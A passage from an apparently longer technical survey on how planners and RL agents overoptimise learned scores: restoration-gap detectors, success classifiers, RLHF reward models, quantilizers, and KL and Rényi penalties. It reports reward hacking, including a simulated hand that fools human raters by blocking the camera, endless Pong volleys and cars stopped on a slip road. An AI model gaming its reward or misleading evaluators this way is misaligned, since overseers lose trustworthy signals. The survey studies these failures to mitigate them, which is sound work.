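Most of these studies measure whether a novelty penalty improves performance, and it often does. This is only indirect evidence about exploitation, because some of a planner's plans could reach abnormal states that the detector scores as normal, and the planner could still perform better than it would without the penalty. Few researchers have examined whether the penalty becomes less reliable as the search gets stronger.

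*Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) reports the most direct test. The planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a whole sequence of states and actions remains. At each step, the planner can also push the sequence towards a higher predicted return. Because the model generates the states together with the actions, a plan may include impossible moves, such as passing through a wall.

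To detect these, Lee and colleagues add noise to a finished plan, let the diffusion model restore it, and measure the average distance between the restored plan and the original, which they call the restoration gap. Restoration usually leaves a feasible plan nearly unchanged but noticeably alters one that crosses a wall. The restoration gap would also catch the plate in mid-air, which the denoising error misses. Noise moves the plate off its balance point, and the model then restores it to the table or the cupboard, three units away in either case.

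Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a threshold on the restoration gap misclassifies a plan. The proof assumes that the slope of the log-density is steeper at every infeasible plan than at any feasible one. The slope is zero for the plate in mid-air, which violates that assumption, so the guarantee does not cover this case even though the score works.

During planning, however, the planner uses a second network, trained to predict the restoration gap, instead of computing the gap itself, and pushes each plan towards a lower prediction. This creates the problem that Boney and colleagues had raised. Lee and colleagues expected it, and warn that errors in the gap predictor could push a plan in the wrong direction.

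Their protection uses an attribution map, which shows how much each part of the plan contributes to the predicted gap. They reasoned that a bad plan usually gets a high gap from several moves in a row, so a single move with an extreme contribution is probably a predictor error. They therefore added a term to the objective that discourages plans whose maps vary sharply from one move to the next. The table gives the average return over 1,000 planning runs in three mazes with a fixed goal.

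| Maze | No penalty | Predicted gap | Predicted gap with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 108.6 | 108.8 | 109.5 |
| Medium | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Large | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |

The penalty makes the most difference in the large maze, where the diffusion model produces more impossible plans. It raises the return there by 11.9 points without protection, and protection adds another 8.5. On a task where a robot arm stacks blocks, the penalty raises the success score from 53.3 to 63.3, and protection raises it to 65.3.

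Lee and colleagues then gave the planner a larger budget in the large maze. Without the protection, it began to produce adversarial plans and its performance fell. Every strength of protection they tried did better than none. This is the pattern expected from overoptimisation, where the learned penalty helps under a moderate search but becomes unreliable under a stronger one.

The experiment does not completely isolate the penalty, because a larger budget also gives the planner more opportunity to exploit the network that predicts the return, which could lower performance in the same way. But the protection helped even though it acts only on the gap predictor, which suggests that the gap predictor was at least partly responsible. One could check this more directly by computing the true restoration gap of a finished plan, which requires adding noise to the plan and restoring it. If the predicted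 gap kept falling as the budget grew while the true gap rose, the planner would be exploiting the penalty.

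## Agents trained against learned rewards and success classifiers

Lee and colleagues saw their gap predictor become less reliable when the planner searched harder. Researchers have measured this kind of decline far more often with learned rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. If nobody can write the reward as a formula, a network can learn it from examples.

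Maximising a learned reward R̂(s) is the same as minimising −R̂(s), so the optimiser's curse applies with −R̂ in place of the abnormality score A. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats a learned reward and a learned simulator, or world model, as the same kind of proxy. Under this view, reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in the learned reward, corresponds to the gap between the simulator and the real world.

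The link is exact for one kind of learned reward, the success classifier, which learns to tell examples of a finished task from other states. Let p(s) be the density of the successes and q(s) the density of the other states, the negatives. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives a state the success probability

D(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)),

and therefore

log [D(s) / (1 − D(s))] = log p(s) − log q(s).

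If the negatives cover all states evenly, q is constant, and the right-hand side is the negative of a density model's abnormality score, up to a constant. Otherwise, the right-hand side is a density ratio that depends on which states the designer supplied as failures.

Many detectors are trained only on normal data, whereas learned rewards are also trained on failures or on people's judgements about which outcome is better. A learned reward can therefore reflect what people approve of. For example, someone comparing two clips of a kitchen can reject the one where a pan handle is within a child's reach, even though a detector would score that clip as normal.

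Learned rewards and abnormality scores also tend to be wrong in different places. Abnormality scores usually rise away from the training data, so an agent that minimises such a score has some reason to stay close to that data. A learned reward may keep rising outside the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model rates even longer answers higher, past the point where length helps.

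### Success classifiers and the states they wrongly accept

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), Fu, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish success states from states that a random policy had visited. They then froze the classifier and trained an agent to reach states that the classifier accepted. A random policy visits few of the states that a trained agent can reach, so the classifier had no negative examples of most of them and may accept some by mistake.

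Their remedy, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier on the agent's own states:

1. A person supplies examples of success.
2. The agent runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The classifier trains to separate the success examples from the recorded states.
4. The agent updates its policy to reach states that the new classifier accepts, and the process repeats from step 2.

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, and the classifier wrongly accepts a mug standing beside it. The agent learns to put the mug there. The next round of classifier training includes many images of a mug beside the coaster as negatives, so their score falls and the agent has to try something else.

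Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: moving through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a point three metres away, and pushing an object with a robot arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials. The last column shows results for an agent that received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
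|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These agents had to meet the goal at every time step. In another version, they had to meet it only once, and the ant with the fixed classifier finished at a distance of 3.93 from the goal, apparently further away than it started.

Wrong acceptances may not explain the whole difference. VICE also beat the true success signal, which contains no errors, on two tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute this to reward shaping, in which the learned reward rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal, making the task easier to learn. The fixed classifier may have failed partly because it gave less of this guidance. Final distances alone cannot separate the two explanations because they do not show how the classifier scored the states where the agents ended up.

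### When real successes become negatives

VICE treats every state the agent visits as a negative, even when the agent has succeeded. Suppose one correct position of the mug makes up 10% of the success examples, and the agent now reaches it 90% of the time. A plain classifier trained on these data would give that position a success probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and this probability would fall further if the agent reached the position more often.

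To counter this, Fu and colleagues built the policy into the classifier:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and p_θ is the part that the network learns. When the agent takes an action more often, π rises and D falls, so p_θ does not have to fall as well. In theory, p_θ recovers the true probability of success once training has converged. But the correction cannot help with a kind of success that is missing from the examples, because the classifier only ever sees it as a negative.

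VICE needs many examples of success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number by letting the robot ask a person for labels. At fixed intervals, the robot picks the state visited since its last question that has the highest predicted probability of success, and asks the person whether it is a success. If the person says yes, the robot adds the state to the positive examples.

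A common rule in active learning is to ask people about the states where the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well. An agent exploits states that the classifier wrongly accepts, and these are among the states the classifier scores highest. For an abnormality detector, the equivalent would be to ask people about the states produced by the planner that have the lowest abnormality scores.

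A real robot arm was trained from camera images on three tasks, with 80 success examples for each and 25 to 75 questions. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

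The combination succeeded every time. The results in the middle columns are less certain than they look, because both single methods varied a lot from run to run when Singh and colleagues repeated the training five times in simulation.

Retraining corrects only the errors that the agent has already reached. It also changes the scores of states in neither training set, so fixing one error can create another. A robot has to carry out a bad plan before the result can serve as a negative example, which is a poor way to learn when the plan could break something, such as a stack of thirty plates.

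A household detector could not use VICE's labels for long, because they would count every evening the robot worked as abnormal. If the robot usually kept the kitchen normal, the detector would learn to recognise evenings when a robot had washed up. Asking people to label selected states avoids this problem, provided they can see what is wrong.

### Endless volleys in Pong

People can also teach a reward by comparing examples of behaviour. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and asked which was better. Their network r̂ gives each moment a reward, and the model assumes that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

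P(1 over 2) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / [exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂)],

where the sums run over the moments in each clip. If one clip's total is higher by 2, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 88%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons of new clips from the agent as it learned. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Each frame of such a volley is ordinary Pong, so a detector that scores single frames would probably give it a low abnormality score, as with the Doom monsters that never fire.

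Christiano and colleagues report that collecting human comparisons of clips throughout training prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Comparisons help only when people can tell success from failure in the clips.

### The hand in front of the camera

In one task from the same project, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing clips could not judge depth well and rewarded what looked like a grasp.

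The abnormality was missed here because the sensor didn't show it, as with the broken glass under the rug. The reward network may have predicted people's choices correctly, but those choices were wrong, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have confirmed the mistake. Asking people for labels, as Singh and colleagues do, could make it worse, because someone looking at the same image would label the false grasp a success and add it to the positive examples.

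OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth. This worked because the researchers had noticed what was wrong and knew what information the picture lacked. A second camera at floor level might do the same for the kitchen, but the designers would first have to think of looking under the rug.

### Measuring reward-model overoptimisation

Developers of language models use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to earn a high reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how much of this training is too much.

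Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

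They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, as a random-sampling planner keeps its best plan. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured the distance from the original model by the KL divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the optimised model's responses y. Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y after and before optimisation. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

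Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward closely followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it held.

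For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Optimising an imperfect proxy therefore still helps up to the peak.

With reinforcement learning, larger proxies raised the peak gain and moved it to a larger d, because β fell smoothly as the proxy grew while α stayed nearly the same. For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

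The same formula also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The general pattern of a rise followed by a fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

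The experiments behind these curves define the gold model's labels as correct. They therefore measure how far a proxy departs from those labels, but not errors in the labels themselves, such as those from the camera problem.

### Larger and retrained reward models

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose the developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is

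k × (d/k) [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. After one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large divergences.

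Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each proxy reward model on the comparisons from every round so far and restarting the language model from its original weights. Some language models that continued from their previous weights never recovered from early overoptimisation, even though the reward model had improved. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever options they chose. Larger proxies did consistently better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes retraining as slowing overoptimisation, with diminishing returns.

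Retraining helped less in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which used a proxy trained to predict an expert model's numerical scores. Regular updates restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the language model overoptimised each updated proxy within 200 training steps. A proxy that was also trained on the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust, which suggests that the content of the labels matters as well as how recent they are.

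The benefit of more data is harder to predict. With more comparisons, Gao and colleagues got better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but the trend was less regular than the one for proxy size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no explicit law for the amount of data. Its own analysis sets separate limits on the data and on the KL divergence, as a step towards accurate scaling laws.

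Overoptimisation also appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

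In these experiments, larger and retrained reward models delayed the decline but did not eliminate it. But the proxies of Gao and colleagues had at most 3 billion parameters and those of Wolf and colleagues at most 160 million, so the results are weak evidence about much larger reward models.

The size of the agent has had less consistent effects. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by almost the same amount. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less reward hacking in larger image-and-text models, though a model with 32 billion parameters still had a hacking rate of 11.9% in the best case. A more capable agent can find more errors in a reward, but it can also earn more reward by doing the task.

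### Anomaly detection for policies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments, including a motorway, an epidemic and an Atari game. For five of these rewards, agents with larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as the network grew.

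In the motorway task, one flawed reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true aim was short journeys. Agents with small networks merged their cars into the traffic and slowed it a little, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway could drive faster and outnumbered the stopped ones, but the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived.

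In most of the environments, the flawed and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, even under policies that hacked the flawed reward. A strong correlation on ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to optimise. Pan and colleagues also found that when cars could set their acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

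Because sudden drops are hard to predict, Pan and colleagues proposed using anomaly detection to find the bad policies. At regular points in a simulated run, the detector compares the probabilities that an unknown policy and a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable, assign to each action. The unknown policy's abnormality score is either the mean or the range of the differences. They tested this on 74 policies, 38 of which they had labelled as problematic. The table gives AUROCs for two ways of measuring the differences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance.

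| Environment and flaw in the reward | Policies | Jensen–Shannon, mean | Hellinger, mean | Hellinger, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, measures only part of the road | 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Epidemic, ignores political cost | 13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

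Each detector fell below 0.60 on at least one task, and none was best on all of them. The samples are small. The first row has seven problematic and three acceptable policies, which make only 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.81 means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. The scores also measure how much a policy differs from the trusted policy, and this difference can arise because the policy is better.

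These policies had optimised flawed rewards and had never trained against the detectors, so the results are closer to an ordinary benchmark than to a test in which an agent searches for states the detector misses. Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could add a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the detector would need to be adversarially robust because the policy would be optimising against it.

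### From language models to planners

The general pattern should carry over to planners. Optimising a learned score may help at first and do harm later, and a more accurate score should let optimisation go further before it does harm. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that more rounds of CEM first raised the success rate and then lowered it.

The fitted constants do not carry over, and neither does the KL divergence as a measure of search. Best-of-n exactly describes a planner that samples at random, so choosing among 9,000 plans gives a KL divergence of 8.1 nats. In the earlier example of a plan made of 100 numbers, moving the centre of CEM's distribution to x = 3.8 adds only 7.2 nats. But narrowing the spread of each number from 1 to 0.1, as CEM might do when it settles on a plan, adds another 181 nats without moving the centre.

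Gao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar amount of optimisation, but the two methods' results were much more similar when plotted against proxy reward. For a planner, plotting true abnormality against the detector score it has reached would likewise make more sense.

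A planner that starts each search afresh has one advantage over a trained policy, because it uses a corrected score at once. Wolf and colleagues' language models, by contrast, could carry the effects of an old reward model in their weights. However, the planner can exploit an error that exists in only one scene, whereas training a policy mostly reinforces behaviour that earns reward across many situations.

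Retraining is less straightforward for a planner because its score also depends on a world model. A reward model for language scores the response that the user will read, whereas a planner's detector scores a predicted state, such as thirty plates in a standing stack. If the real stack would fall, a person labeling the prediction would still be right to call it normal, so retraining the detector on that label wouldn't fix the error. The designer would have to correct the world model instead, using the results of plans that the robot has carried out.

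## Limiting how far the planner searches

A designer can also accept that the detector has errors and limit how far the planner can exploit them. Taylor and colleagues list this as a separate research problem, "mild optimization", which aims to build a system that stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well, instead of using more resources to get a slightly better score. Stopping CEM after ten rounds, as on the Wall task, is a crude version. Other versions change what the planner gains from a low score, or which plans it is likely to pick.

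### Clamping the score

The simplest change is to replace A with max(A − τ, 0), the floor from the earlier discussion of the optimiser's curse, where τ is the level of A on ordinary evenings. The table below compares the three earlier plans for clearing the table with a fourth, in which the robot washes up and then moves every jar and chair to its average position. To keep the sums short, the example applies the floor to the score of the whole plan, with τ = 2 and λ = 1.

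| Plan | Task cost | Abnormality score | J without clamp | J with clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the plates and put them away | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Wash up, then move everything to its average position | 11 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 11 |
| Sweep everything into the bin | 3 | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Put the dirty plates in the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Without the clamp, the planner chooses rearranging the kitchen over washing up, because the lower score outweighs the extra work. With the clamp, it no longer does. But it still puts the dirty plates in the cupboard, because the clamp only reduces that plan's advantage over washing up from 6 + λ to 6, whatever λ is.

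A reader commenting on the online essay *When to use quantilization* argues for caps of this kind. Suppose a school pays teachers more for higher pupil test scores, but only up to a pass mark. Good teachers can reach the mark without teaching to the test, so those who care about their pupils have no reason to do it. Similarly, a robot that can reach the clamp by washing up can't raise its score further by doing something strange. But the argument relies on teachers who care about more than their pay, and a planner has no aim beyond J.

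Caps can also discard information. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its designer clipped its rewards. A floor at the normal end of the scale mostly avoids this problem because it keeps the differences between abnormal states. A ceiling at the abnormal end would remove the differences between states that score above it, so a robot might have no reason to prefer a broken glass to a burning kitchen.

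### Quantilizers

A clamped planner still picks the single plan that scores best on its objective. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent, called a quantilizer, that instead picks at random from many good plans. It needs a base distribution over plans, D, that the designer trusts. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by its objective and draws one from the best fraction q of D, keeping the plans' relative probabilities from D.

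Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. The plans in the best fraction have a total base probability of q, so each of them becomes 1/q times as likely and every other plan gets probability zero. (A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability remains.) Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that plan a does when the robot carries it out. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

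Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a),

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one base plan in a million is disastrous and q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks a disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 times. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan ranks in the best 1%.

The bound doesn't depend on how good the detector is. Since h measures harm in the real kitchen, it includes harm from greasy plates the detector misses, a stack the world model wrongly expects to stand, and glass under the rug.

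The robot's usual objective, task cost plus λ times an abnormality score, has no such guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that maximise a similar sum, of reward and similarity to demonstrations, each weighted. With a continuous range of actions, such an agent settles on one action that the demonstrations almost never contain, and nothing limits the hidden harm of that action. Carey also restates Taylor's result that the quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance among strategies that use only the base distribution's plans and have the same limit on Q(a)/D(a).

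### What a quantilizer needs and costs

The bound is useful only if the base distribution rarely produces dangerous plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another online essay, notes that nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe actions, and suggests training a generative model on what people do. For the kitchen, this would be a model of how people clear up after dinner, translated into the robot's movements. Any errors in the model become part of the base distribution. If the model gives a total probability of one in 10,000 to dangerous plans that no person would follow, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could pick one of them up to 1% of the time.

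The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the objective are harms rather than benefits. In Carey's version, an unseen reward I(a) is added to the explicit one, and its average over the demonstrations is at least −k. The quantilizer loses at most k/q from I(a) if I(a) is never positive, but this guarantee fails if I(a) can be positive without limit, because rare, large benefits can offset frequent harms in the average. For example, demonstrators might sometimes stop to turn off a gas tap that someone left on. This takes time and doesn't improve the score, so a quantilizer that picks from the fastest 1% of plans might never turn off the tap.

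MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that risk accumulates across plans. If the robot makes 100 plans an evening, each with an independent one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 97%, compared with 3.6% at the base rate of one in a million. Quantilizing each action separately is worse. With q = 0.01, a particular sequence of five actions could become 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely as in the base distribution.

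The guarantee requires a weaker search. In the earlier example of a 100-number plan, where abnormality rises and the score falls as x increases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks plans with an average x of about 2.7. The best of 9,000 random plans has an x of 3.8, and CEM passes 4 in its second round. The quantilizer therefore moves less far towards the missed abnormality, but it would also fall short of an excellent plan equally far out.

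Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with flawed rewards by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In one game, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the true aim was to stay up and travel far. Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in every game. In the hopping game, for instance, they made the robot lean forward until it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in all three games.

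Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games, including pinball, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the networks only approximate a quantilizer and learn from a sample of the base distribution.

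*Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives a more general reason for scepticism. Picking from the best fraction q takes about 1/q samples, and to the extent that the result is more powerful than the generative model, it is also more dangerous. A commenter replies that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that optimise without a generative model, and are meant to be safer than those when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. Clearing a table is probably such a task, since most recorded evenings end with a clean one. The quantilizer can still pick any abnormality that the base distribution contains and the detector misses. If guests have occasionally put greasy plates in the cupboard to save time, the quantilizer may do so up to 100 times as often.

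### KL penalties and heavy tails

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. A planner can do the same with a base distribution π₀ over plans. It chooses a new distribution π to minimise

E_π[J(a)] + β KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution makes cheap plans exponentially more likely:

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(−J(a)/β) / Z,

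with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail completely when the errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the base can hardly improve it. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". In the formula above, Z becomes infinite, so no value of β gives the objective an optimum.

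If a detector occasionally makes very large errors, a planner can substantially lower its average score, with little KL divergence, by making those errors slightly more common. Suppose the detector's score is too low by more than t points with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion plans. A policy that makes them occur in 1% of plans lowers its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Making errors above a million points occur once in 100,000 plans lowers the average by the same amount with 0.0003 nats. If the errors were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, 0.15 nats would lower the average by at most 0.55 points, and 0.0003 nats by at most 0.02.

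A negative log-density could have errors like these because it may have no lower limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, which also supports clamping the score. A clamped score cannot fall below zero, so the detector cannot produce the extreme values. But under the penalty, the planner can still prefer an abnormal state that the detector misses if its task cost is low.

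Light tails alone do not guarantee that the true value keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. In their example without independence, the true value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so harder selection cannot keep improving the true value. They also use this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation in reward models that may well have had light tails.

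### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. For random text, the smaller model's rewards were roughly Gaussian and the larger model's were ambiguous. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 responses written by a language model were also roughly Gaussian. Kwa and colleagues then used a gradient-based attack to search for high-reward text. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The attack covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

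More recent work suggests that optimisation can produce heavier tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing it raw tokens, which need not form sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian, which a sample of ordinary outputs would not have revealed. The attacked model's reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

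Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π‖π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ π(a) [π(a)/π₀(a)]^(α−1).

The KL divergence is the limit of the Rényi divergence as its order α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to plans whose probability has risen by a large factor, and as α goes to infinity the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest such factor. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises no plan's probability by more than a factor of 100, so it keeps the infinite-order divergence at or below log 100, about 4.6 nats. The next table shows how likely a plan with a base probability of one in a million can become when each divergence is at most 4.6 nats.

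| Divergence limited to 4.6 nats | Highest probability of the plan |
|---|---|
| KL | 38% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1% |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.01% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In the token attack, Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 reduced the upper tail, and the separate model's score levelled off instead of falling. They saw much the same contrast when they made a reward heavy-tailed by raising it to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign.

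These results warrant caution, partly because the experiments measured true quality with another reward model rather than human judges. They also used the same penalty weight for every order of Rényi divergence. For the same policy, a higher-order Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

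One defense of the KL penalty is that training may not find a bad policy even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during training, in which case the true value may grow too. Another approach is to look for regions where the proxy is more accurate, instead of limiting the distance from the base policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) links a reward model's accuracy to how flat the optimum is, and reports that steering training towards flat regions worked better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments.

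### Sampling whole plans with Diffuser

A planner can also avoid most of the search by generating plausible plans directly. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) observed that strong planners exploit learned models, and introduced Diffuser to generate plans this way. Like the planner that Lee and colleagues used, Diffuser is a diffusion model trained on recorded sequences of states and actions.

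Without a task, Diffuser only imitates its recordings. Write p(τ) for the probability that it gives a plan τ (here a whole sequence of states and actions rather than a threshold). To include a task, the planner samples from a distribution proportional to

p(τ) h(τ),

where h(τ) is larger for plans that do the task better. If the task is to reach a certain state, the planner can fix that state at the end of the plan and let the model fill in the rest, so there is no learned score to exploit. For other tasks, Janner and colleagues set h to the exponential of the total reward. This is the KL solution from above with β = 1 and −J as the reward, so an exact sampler would share its weakness to heavy-tailed errors.

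Diffuser doesn't sample from this distribution exactly. Janner and colleagues train a second network to predict a plan's total reward, R̂, and use it as a guide:

1. The planner starts with random numbers in place of every state and action.
2. The diffusion model proposes a slightly less noisy plan, with mean μ and covariance Σ.
3. The planner moves the mean to μ + wΣ∇R̂(μ), where w sets the strength of the guidance, and draws the next version of the plan around it.
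4. It resets the first state to the robot's actual state and repeats from step 2 until no noise remains.
5. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again.

Step 3 follows the slope of a learned score, so it can raise R̂'s errors as well as the true reward, just as gradient descent does. The diffusion model pulls the plan back towards the recordings at every step, which limits these errors but doesn't prevent them.

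### Whether guidance brings the problem back

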